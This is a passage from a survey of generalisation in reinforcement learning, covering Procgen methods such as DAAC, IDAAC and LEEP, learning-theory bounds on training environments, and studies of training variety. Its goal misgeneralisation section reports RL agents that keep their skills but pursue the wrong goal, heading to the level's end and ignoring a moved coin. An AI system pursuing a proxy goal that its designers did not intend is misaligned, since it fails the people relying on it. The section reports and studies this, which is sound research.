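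A more direct test is to stop value predictions from shaping the policy. Giving the policy its own network is not enough, because its learning signal is too sparse and noisy to teach a network much about images. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the policy network a second task, which is to predict the advantage of each action. An advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour in the same position, so it depends much less on how many steps remain. They call this method DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic). Its policy network maximises

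J + α_s·S − α_a·L,

where J is PPO's clipped objective, S is a bonus for randomness in the policy, L is the mean squared error of the predicted advantages, and the two α's are weights. A separate value network supplies the estimates from which DAAC calculates the advantages.

An extended version, IDAAC, adds another network that predicts which of two moments in an episode came first from the policy network's features for each. The policy network is trained to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which discourages it from encoding how much of the level is left.

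The researchers tested both methods on all 16 Procgen games under the benchmark's easy protocol, with ten runs per game. With PPO's score set to 100, DAAC scored 162 on unseen levels and IDAAC 164. The best competing method, phasic policy gradient (PPG), scored 152. PPG did better on the training levels, scoring 145 to IDAAC's 132.

The averages hide large differences between games, as these returns show:

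| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, unseen levels | IDAAC, training levels | IDAAC, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| caveflyer | 6.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

In plunder, IDAAC's test score is more than four times PPO's, but PPO also did badly on its training levels, so most of the improvement comes from learning the game better. In maze, the generalisation gap falls from 3.6 to 0.8, almost entirely because the training score drops. In heist, IDAAC scores 3.5 on unseen levels, which only matches a policy that cannot see the screen. IDAAC's clearest success is in bigfish. Over the 14 games other than bigfish and plunder, IDAAC beats PPO by an average of about 34% and PPG beats PPO by about 31%, so IDAAC's lead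 over PPG comes mostly from bigfish and plunder.

Two variants of DAAC give better evidence about the cause. In one, the separate policy network predicted values instead of advantages. In the other, a single network learned the policy, the values and the advantages together. Both did worse than DAAC on unseen levels, which suggests that value predictions do harm the policy. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge they have no firm theoretical explanation for why advantages work better.

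PPG complicates the argument because it deliberately trains its policy network to predict values in a separate phase and still generalises far better than PPO. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) notes this apparent contradiction and compares Procgen agents that had separate policy and value networks with agents that used one network for both. Compared with the shared network's features, the separate policy network's features carried 20% less information about which level the agent was in but 37% more about values. The separate value network's features carried 35% more information about the level.

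This result supports part of the original argument. A network that predicts values does learn to identify the level, and separating the networks keeps some of that information out of the policy. However, information about values seems harmless without the details that identify a level, which may be why it doesn't hurt PPG. Garcin and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the generalisation gap that decreases as the policy's features contain less information about the level.

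A 20% reduction leaves most of the level information in place, and some of it usually has to stay. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and needs only two internal states, one for accepting a part and one for rejecting it. If some levels have more defective parts than others, even those two states carry some information about the level, because the agent rejects parts more often in those levels.

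The timing of value learning may also matter. In tests with 200 Procgen levels, *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the value network memorised less when its updates lagged behind the policy's. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) links memorisation to the start of training, when the network's prediction targets have little structure.

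### Uncertainty that appears only at test time

Even an agent that avoids all of these problems can learn the wrong strategy from a small training set. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map that always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so the map is the better choice there, but it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

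In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see everything that matters. The zoo map shows exactly where the otters are, so the zoo is not a POMDP in the usual sense. But a robot that cannot reliably read new maps is in much the same position as if the otters' location were hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call this robot's problem an epistemic POMDP. Each episode takes place in a world drawn at random from those that fit the training data, with more plausible worlds more likely to be drawn, and the agent has to act without knowing which world it is in. If the starting assumptions about plausible worlds are right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

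A guessing game built from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, demonstrates the effect. The agent sees a picture and guesses its category until it is right, with a limit of 20 guesses and a point lost for each wrong one. After training on 10,000 pictures, it gets the category of each of them right on the first guess. If its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess until it runs out of guesses, because the picture hasn't changed.

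Suppose the training pictures suggest that a new picture has a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat. An agent that always guesses "shirt" loses nothing if the picture is a shirt and 20 points if it is a coat, for an average loss of 2. An agent with a memory can guess "shirt" and then "coat", for an average loss of 0.1.

An agent without a memory does best to hedge. Let p(y) be the chance that category y is correct and π(y) the probability that the agent guesses it on each attempt. If y is correct, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. Ignoring the limit of 20, the expected number of wrong guesses is

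Σ p(y)·(1/π(y) − 1).

This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). In the example, √0.9 is three times √0.1, so the agent should guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, which loses 0.6 points on average. On a training picture of a shirt, guessing with these probabilities would lose a third of a point on average, while always guessing "shirt" loses nothing. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the policy that does worst on the new picture.

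In image classification, where there is only one guess per picture, committing to the most likely category is best in both training and testing. Committing becomes a problem in reinforcement learning because the agent acts many times in the same unfamiliar situation. In the experiment, two modified agents matched the original's training performance but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories from most to least likely. Similarly, Keshari's miner agents beat chance on unseen levels only when they sampled their actions.

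Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching path with a reward at either the far left or the far right end. The best policy without a memory picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps turning the same way, so it finds the reward on half its attempts. With ten forks, a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each of the last nine lowers the success rate to about 19%. PPO's usual bonus for randomness applies in every state, whether or not hedging is useful there.

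LEEP trains four policies with PPO, each on a different random sample of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The combined policy therefore strongly favours an action only when the four policies agree on it, and otherwise spreads its probability across several actions. A penalty during training pushes each policy towards the combined one.

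Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with a single PPO agent on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels, five runs per game and the same total amount of experience for each method. LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels in maze, heist and dodgeball, and about the same in bigfish. When they trained both on only 50 maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training until it was lower than that of an untrained, random policy, while LEEP's did not.

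Part of the improvement comes from using several policies. In maze and heist, four policies without the penalty beat PPO, although they did not match LEEP. Averaging the four policies' probabilities worked less well than taking the highest, as the theory would suggest, because an average gives less weight to an action that only one policy favours. Ghosh and colleagues describe four policies as a crude approximation of the agent's real uncertainty. All four also learn from the same set of 200 levels, so they can all make the same mistake with high confidence.

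### What changes inside the network

If agents trained on few levels depend on false cues, their networks should contain different features from those of agents trained on many. Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on a practically unlimited number of levels and found recognisable features that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the edges of platforms. When they trained the same architecture on only 100 levels, most features were hard to interpret and focused on irrelevant background objects. The value predicted by this second network also rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. Raileanu and Fergus saw the same steady rise in PPO agents trained on 200 levels but not in those trained on 10,000.

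Hilton and colleagues proposed a diversity hypothesis to explain this. It holds that a network tends to form interpretable features of a given kind if, and only if, its training data vary enough in that respect. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects. The game has only a few small visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular colour combinations instead.

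To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features per agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. All the agents solved more than 99% of their training levels. The table averages the test scores over both agents and the ratings over both agents and both researchers:

| Training levels | Unseen levels solved (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) |
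|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

Both columns rise overall, but between 100 and 1,000 levels the test score improves by 11 points while the features become no easier to interpret. With 3,000 training levels, the agents solve 90% of new levels even though people can interpret only about a third of their features. An agent can evidently generalise fairly well with features that people can't interpret, at least so far.

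The ratings are also rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the shape of the value predictions, and they stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The test still gives some independent support for the idea that agents trained on few levels pick up irrelevant cues, because the researchers examined the features directly instead of inferring them from test scores.

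### More levels or a different algorithm

Fixing missing coverage requires new material, usually more levels, although altering the training images can supply some kinds of variety. Adding levels also makes memorisation and false cues less useful, because a background that identifies one level out of 100 is little help when thousands share it. The value function also becomes less accurate at predicting each level's length. For these last three problems, a better algorithm can make up for some of the missing levels. None of the studies measured how much each cause contributes to the generalisation gap, and the shares probably differ from game to game.

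Training on more levels reduces the agent's uncertainty at test time but never quite eliminates it. In the guessing example, suppose more training raises the agent's confidence in "shirt" from 90% to a justified 99%. Always guessing "shirt" then loses an average of 0.2 points, about the same as the best hedge without a memory. An agent that remembers its mistakes loses an average of only 0.01. More training data can remove the need for random hedging, but an agent that adapts during the episode still does better.

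A new algorithm may achieve little when training levels are scarce. In heist, after training on 200 levels, IDAAC scored 3.5 out of 10 on unseen ones, and Horsch and colleagues' agent scored 4.1. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a much simpler agent, with five convolutional layers instead of the usual 15, that averaged 9.99 there. It trained on unlimited levels with ordinary PPO, and its developers say it could not learn a successful policy from the standard 200 to 500. It also trained for about 800 million steps, compared with 25 million for the other two, so the number of levels may not explain the whole difference.

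## How many environments theory says are needed

The experiments show how many levels particular agents needed in particular games. Learning theorists try to prove a general limit on how far an agent's performance can drop when it moves from N training environments to new ones. An environment here is a single MDP, such as one level of a game, drawn at random from a distribution.

### Each level counts as one sample

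Suppose every return lies between 0 and 1, like the chance of solving a level. Fix one policy π before drawing any levels. It has some expected return in each level, so N randomly drawn levels give N independent samples of that number. Let Ĵ(π) be its average over the N training levels and J(π) its average over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε:

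P( |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²).

But training picks the policy after seeing the levels, and it tends to pick one that those levels happen to flatter. The limit therefore has to hold for every policy that training could pick. If these form a finite set Π, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 2|Π|·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most

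√( (ln|Π| + ln(2/δ)) / (2N) ).

For a million policies and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.8 + 3.7 = 17.5. The gap is then at most 0.26 with 125 levels, 0.13 with 500 and 0.05 with 4,000. Halving the limit takes four times as many levels. The number of policies matters much less, since going from a million to a trillion raises the limit by only a third.

Training for more steps on the same levels doesn't reduce this limit. Replaying a level gives a better estimate of the policy's return there, but the derivation already assumes that return is known exactly. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, let the agent practise on each training task without limit, and their version of the bound still depends on N. They bound the regret, or how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy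 available. The regret can be twice the gap, because the trained policy may be worse than it looked in training and the best policy may be better than it looked.

"Best" here means the single policy with the highest average return across environments, which can still perform poorly. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) constructs environments that have opposite best actions and that an agent can't tell apart in advance. With returns between 0 and 1, every policy's return is on average at least 0.5 below that of the best policy for each environment, however many environments it trained on.

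### Why the bound is too loose for neural networks

A neural network can represent far more than a million policies. A network with 500,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 11 million. With 4,000 levels, the formula then limits the gap to 37, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would take about 2.2 billion levels, roughly half of all the level seeds in CoinRun.

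Many of those settings give nearly identical policies, so Ye and colleagues count only policies that differ noticeably. They use a covering number, which is the number of policies needed to have one close to every policy in the set. Their algorithm comes within ε of the best average performance after training on a number of environments proportional to the logarithm of the covering number, divided by ε². For a smooth network, that logarithm still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the improvement is limited.

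The formula also gets the rate wrong for CoinRun. Going from 500 to 4,000 levels should shrink the gap by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, IMPALA-CNN's gap shrank about tenfold, from 18.9 percentage points to 1.8. This is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit. Nature-CNN's gap shrank by a factor of 2.3, which is closer to 2.8, but part of the decrease came from worse training scores, so the closer match is probably a coincidence.

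At 500 levels, IMPALA-CNN's gap of 0.19 is above the 0.13 limit for a million policies, while at 4,000 levels its gap of 0.02 is well below the limit of 0.05. No single value of |Π|, the number of policies, describes the network well at both 500 and 4,000 levels. A plausible reason is that the bound has to cover the policy whose training performance is most misleading, whereas a network trained on enough levels tends to learn one that generalises.

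A different way of measuring the choice of policies gives useful guarantees even for neural networks. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, train a probability distribution P over policies instead of a single policy. Before seeing any training environments, they fix a starting distribution P₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost in new environments, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

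training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ),

where KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution. If P₀ covers a million policies evenly and training settles on one of them, KL is ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, the same as in the finite bound. If training only rules out half of them, KL is ln 2, or 0.7. The penalty therefore depends on how much the agent had to learn from its particular training environments, and the total number of possible policies matters only through that.

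Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the whole expression, so the agent moves away from P₀ only when this improves training performance enough to lower the total. With 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, they could guarantee that a wheeled robot would cross at least 87.9% of new ones without a collision. For a robot arm controlled by a neural network, training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% at grasping new ones. A policy for a small drone, trained on 1,000 simulated courses, had a guarantee of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. These tasks are narrower than most Procgen games, but the results show that a guarantee is possible with a realistic N.

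### A worst case, and what regularisation can do

An agent with a memory can choose its action from everything it has seen so far. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task, T, and so does ln|Π|. Tamar and colleagues prove that some problems do need exponentially many training tasks, so this growth isn't just a weakness of the bound.

The example has 2^T equally likely tasks, each with its own binary code of T digits. At each step the agent sees the next digit of the code, with a tiny chance of error. Its actions have no effect until the end, when it chooses between two actions. One has no penalty and the other has a penalty of 1, and the code determines which is which in an arbitrary way. An agent that knew the right action for every code would receive almost no penalty on average.

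Suppose T is 20, which gives about a million tasks, and the agent trains on a million random draws. Some tasks come up more than once, and about 37% never come up (the chance of missing a particular task is close to 1/e). The agent can only guess on those, because it learns nothing about one code from training on another and can only memorise the ones it sees. If the free actions were assigned at random, it guesses wrong half the time, for an average loss of about 0.18 across all tasks. The same happens at any T if the number of draws is 2^T. Reducing the loss to 0.05 would take about 2.4 million draws at T = 20, and each extra digit in the code doubles that number.

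Tamar and colleagues also prove that regularisation can help a policy generalise. They add a penalty to the training objective, weighted by λ, that is smallest when the policy gives every action the same probability. The proof relies on algorithmic stability, which means that removing any one task from the training set barely changes how the trained policy performs. Little of a stable policy's training score can come from memorising individual tasks, so that score should be close to its score on new tasks.

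Specifically, removing one of the N training tasks changes the regularised cost on any task by at most

β = 2D²C²T²A / (λN),

where C is the largest cost per step and A is the number of actions. D measures how differently the tasks can behave. If the agent follows the same policy in two tasks, no history is more than D times as likely in one as in the other. Since β shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the limit on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A larger λ makes the policy more stable but also pushes it towards acting at random, which adds up to 2λT to the regret.

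Regularisation doesn't help with the binary-code problem. Two tasks with different codes produce almost entirely different histories, so D is enormous. Tamar and colleagues have a second bound for finite sets of tasks, which replaces D with the probability of the rarest task, but that probability is only 1 in 2^T in the binary-code problem.

Even in easy cases, the second bound is far too loose to be used for choosing the number of tasks. One such case has 100 equally likely tasks, with ten steps, two actions and costs of up to 1 per step. Even at the best value of λ, the bound requires about 13 billion draws to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a regret below a tenth of the maximum. Yet 500 draws would include more than 99% of the tasks on average. The result does show that regularisation can remove the exponential dependence on T when the tasks are few or similar enough.

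### Similar environments can still be intractable

In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove that generalisation can be intractable even when the environments are nearly identical and one policy is best in all of them. They define a condition called Weak Proximity, under which the environments have the same states and actions, similar rewards and transitions, and a shared policy that is close to optimal in each of them from the starting state.

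If the differences are small enough, the problem is trivial because a policy that is good in one environment is good in all of them. For example, a reward difference of at most 0.0001 per step changes the return of a 100-step episode by at most 0.01. The problem becomes hard when the differences per step are around 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode and the total return is at most 1. Malik and colleagues construct a branching tree of paths in which the agent can quickly solve any single environment, but the path that works in all of them is hidden. Finding a policy within 0.25 of the best can take exponentially many queries, where a query means trying one action in one state.

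In this result, the agent can already sample as many training environments as it likes, so adding more doesn't help. All the environments share the same deterministic transitions, so with two actions and 30 steps there are about a billion possible paths, each equivalent to one policy. By the finite-class bound, about 800 environments are enough to identify a path within 0.25 of the best with 95% confidence, but the agent would have to compare all the paths to find it. So a training set can contain enough information to generalise even when no practical algorithm can extract it.

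The stronger condition, Strong Proximity, requires the shared policy to be close to optimal from every state, including states it would never reach itself. Malik and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this case when the environments share deterministic transitions. At each step, the algorithm samples a batch of environments, tries every action, estimates the best return still achievable afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. It can fail under Weak Proximity because the best way to continue after a bad move may differ between environments, in which case no single policy can achieve the average of those best returns. Strong Proximity prevents this by requiring the shared policy to be close to optimal even after a bad move.

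The number of environments needed at each step is (H²/ε²)·ln(2HA/δ), where A is the number of actions. With ten steps, two actions, an allowed error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 67,000 environments per step. The requirement no longer grows exponentially with H, but it is still large for such a small problem.

### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded episodes, with no further practice. This adds a second source of error, since the recordings may not cover the actions that a good policy would take. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* keeps the two apart. It analyses two algorithms that learn from n environments with K recorded episodes each. When the recordings explore each environment well, the error for both is at most roughly

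a/√n + b/√K,

where a and b depend on the problem. More episodes reduce only the second term, so they can't make up for having too few environments.

The first algorithm, PERM, estimates each policy's value separately in every environment, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, and picks the policy with the highest average. For PERM, a depends on the covering number of the policy set, so its bound has the same problem with large networks as the earlier ones. The second, PPPO, goes through the environments one at a time, updates its policy after each, and then returns one of the n policies at random. Its value of a depends only on the number of actions and the length of the episode. PPPO fixes each policy before using the next environment's data, so each environment tests a policy that was not trained on it.

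That avoids counting policies, but the guarantee still requires about 108,000 environments for ten steps, 15 actions and an error of a tenth of the maximum return. It holds with a probability of only two thirds.

The recordings also have to show which environment each episode came from. If an action works in one environment and backfires in another, and skilled players took it only where it works, the pooled data will contain only its successes. The same analysis gives an example in which an algorithm trained on unlabelled data picks actions with a true average return of 0 instead of one that averages 0.5.

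### What has to be true for a small number to be enough

One helpful structure is a family of tasks that varies in only a few ways. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) consider an agent looking for a goal somewhere on a semicircle. There are infinitely many possible positions, but one number, the angle, describes each task. Their method centres a narrow bell curve on each training task's parameters and trains the agent on tasks drawn from the resulting smooth distribution, which fills in the gaps between the original tasks.

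If d numbers describe each task and the true distribution is smooth, the regret shrinks roughly as (ln N/N)^(1/(2+d)), where N is the number of training tasks. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the regret takes 8 times as many tasks when d is 1 and about 4,000 times as many when d is 10. The regret grows only linearly with the length of the task. This result suits physical quantities such as an angle or a friction coefficient, but it doesn't apply directly to game seeds, which lack that smoothness. Chapman and colleagues rely on similar smoothness to extrapolate from a single training context.

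An agent also needs fewer training environments if a few environments account for most of the probability. Ye and colleagues study agents that can keep practising in the test environment. Their algorithm first collects a small set of policies that together suit nearly all the training environments, then tries them in turn in the test environment. The number of training environments it needs grows with the number of environments that make up nearly all of the distribution. That second number can be small even when there are infinitely many possible environments.

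When the environments are numerous and varied, a small training set can suffice only if a simple rule works in most of them and training favours such rules. Suppose that in the binary-code problem the free action depended only on the first digit, and that the agent considered only rules based on a single digit, plus the two rules that ignore the code. With 20 digits, there are 42 such rules. Each wrong rule fits a random training task at most half the time, so ten random tasks would rule out all the wrong rules about 96% of the time. Without those assumptions, an agent facing the same million tasks needs more than two million draws to get its average cost down to 0.05.

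## When more levels do not mean more variety

The level-count curves and most of the theoretical bounds are based on the assumption that training and test levels are drawn at random from the same distribution. Each extra level is then another sample of what varies at test time, so the number of levels is a reasonable proxy for training diversity. The proxy fails if the agent rarely reaches most of its training levels, or if something that varies across the test levels is the same in every training level.

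### Levels the agent never reaches

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on Procgen levels in a fixed order, using the easy setting and four runs per game. Each episode began on the same first level. The agent moved on when it finished a level, and the episode ended as soon as it failed, which is roughly how agents train on Atari games. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game.

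Training scores rose in most games as the agents became competent at the first several levels, which on its own would have looked like steady progress. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, test scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Variety here depends on how many levels the agent plays, and how often it plays each one. Suppose it finishes each level 80% of the time. It then reaches the tenth level in 13% of episodes and the 20th in 1.4%, and the first five levels make up two thirds of all the levels it plays. Adding a million levels to the end of the sequence would barely change what it trains on.

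### The coin at the end of every level

CoinRun's generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right. The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earn the same reward in every level, so the agent can't learn which one its designers intended, however many of these levels it trains on.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more levels than are needed to close the ordinary generalisation gap. When they then moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents still coped with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong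 goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the training levels. Randomising the coin in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in a training set of 100,000, was enough to make the agents miss it much less often, and larger shares helped more. The experiment doesn't show whether randomising it in four levels out of 200 would work as well.

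An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident quite often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moves right and jumps got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding obstacles rather than from seeking the coin.

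In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues used about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues, with a different algorithm and ten runs. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level still failed when it was moved, and they scored almost the same when it was invisible. But varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to collect it wherever it was.

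The policy and the value function learned slightly different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the value function predicted high returns near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall passable, the predicted value was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In ordinary levels the wall stops the agent, so this difference never showed during training.

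### How much variation is enough

The 2% figure doesn't hold for other games. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, then let it appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

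In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used three grid-world games to measure the share of training levels in which a simple rule must fail before agents stop following it. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so the rule "go to the corner" works in most levels. They varied the share from 0.001% to 10% and generated new levels throughout training. Agents kept to the simple rule until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third.

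Their explanation starts from the fact that training never finds a perfect policy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the simple rule fails in a share α of levels. An agent that always follows the rule loses at most 1 in each level where it fails and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε. When α is 1%, correcting the mistake would raise the average return by at most 0.01. Drawing more levels from the same generator doesn't change α.

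One remedy is to change how often the agent plays each level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret (it falls far short of the best possible return) on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so a method that favours high-regret levels will show it more of these. In the corner game, every method of this kind that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried worked when just 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. In a game with keys and chests, however, one method that used a rough estimate of regret did worse than random sampling. Replaying levels also can't help if the generator never produces informative ones.

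### Generated levels and human-designed ones

A generator usually leaves out more than one factor, and its designers may not know which. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* trained agents on generated levels of four simple games, then tested them on five human-designed levels of each. The agents got a new level in every episode. At high difficulty, the generators could produce around 10^24 different levels, so levels were unlikely to repeat.

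For some agents the difficulty was fixed at the maximum, and for others it rose after each win and fell after each loss. The table shows whichever method did better on the hardest generated levels, with scores on the human-designed levels averaged over all five:

| Game | Generated levels, score | Generated levels, maximum | Human-designed levels, score | Human-designed levels, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
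| Solarfox | 32.4 | 51.8 | 28.4 | 46.0 |
| Zelda | 4.5 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Boulderdash | 8.3 | 29.8 | 7.0 | 50.0 |
| Frogs | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In Solarfox, agents earned about 62% of the maximum on both generated and human-designed levels, although this figure comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, they won 57% of the generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. All the agents had a practically endless supply of training levels, so the difference must come from the games and their generators.

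In one comparison in Zelda, agents trained on four of the five human-designed levels scored 1.9 on the fifth, while the best agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels scored about 1.0. On generated levels, the first group scored 2.4 and the second 4.3. One test level is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that a training level helps only if it resembles the test levels in relevant ways.

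To compare the human-designed levels with the generated ones, the researchers generated 1,000 levels per game, reduced each layout to a point on a two-dimensional map, and looked for clusters. This explained some of the agents' failures. One human-designed Frogs level lay far from all the generated ones because it has a river on the starting row, where the generator never puts one. The other four lay near a small cluster of generated levels, but the agents lost on these four too, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

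The map predicted performance no better in the other games. All the human-designed levels in Boulderdash were distant outliers, while Zelda had no outliers, yet the agents' share of the maximum score fell by about half on the human-designed levels in both games. Similar-looking layouts evidently don't guarantee that the same skills will work.

### Variety in levels and variety in other players

In games with several players, the other players can vary as well as the levels. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied these two kinds of variety separately in four grid-world games. In HarvestPatch, six players share apples that regrow only if some are left unpicked. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their goals without colliding. Overcooked has two players cooking soup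 together, and Capture the Flag has two teams of two.

They first trained agents that played only with copies of themselves, on between 1 and 10,000 levels. Scores on 100 unseen levels rose with the number of training levels in every game, and the generalisation gap was close to zero by about 1,000. Scores on the training levels sometimes fell. In Capture the Flag, the researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

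| Training levels | Rating on a training level | Rating on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

All the agents had practised on the training level in the table. Agents with 100 training levels rate 121 points higher on it than those with 10,000, but 121 points lower on unseen levels. A 121-point lead means winning about two matches in three. Agents trained on this level alone played it worst, perhaps because they had no easier levels to start on. Some variety therefore helped even on the familiar level, but training on more than 100 levels reduced the agents' specialised skill.

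An agent's score also depended on how its companions had been trained. In HarvestPatch, agents scored highest when they had trained on one level and played alongside five agents that had trained on 10,000 levels. The agents trained on one level may have been harvesting greedily while their companions held back, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

McKee and colleagues then kept the number of levels at one and trained agents in groups of up to eight, or 16 in Capture the Flag. To check that larger groups were more varied, they introduced expected action variation, roughly the probability that two agents picked at random from the group will choose different actions in the same situation. It increased with group size in all four games. Training in more varied groups made agents better at Overcooked and Capture the Flag, with the largest gain between one agent and two, but made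 no measurable difference in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation.

Training on varied levels can sometimes substitute for training with varied partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with copies of themselves in a huge range of generated kitchens. They compared these with agents trained with varied partners in one kitchen, also for 3 billion steps. The agents trained in many kitchens did better on average with unfamiliar AI partners in five standard kitchens, even though they had never seen those kitchens and the other agents had trained in them. The agents trained with varied partners scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

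Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in one kitchen learns instructions such as "move to the third cell from the left", while an agent trained in many has to learn how cooking works. Extra training in a single kitchen improved the agents' play with new partners there but made them worse in new kitchens. The advantage of training in many kitchens was smaller with human partners. When 80 participants played in two of the standard kitchens, the agents trained in many kitchens outscored one method based on varied partners but not the best such method, which had trained in those two kitchens. Participants still rated the agents trained in many kitchens as better partners.

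### Measuring variety without counting

McKee and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may differ in ways that are irrelevant to the agents. Instead of counting levels, researchers can compare the settings the generator used for each one, such as the height of obstacles. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) points out that these settings have to be put on a common scale, and that the scale differs between kinds of environment. For instance, someone has to decide how many extra enemies are equivalent to a wider gap. Two levels with identical settings can also differ greatly if the generator adds its own randomness. The method doesn't work for Procgen's seed numbers because they are arbitrary.

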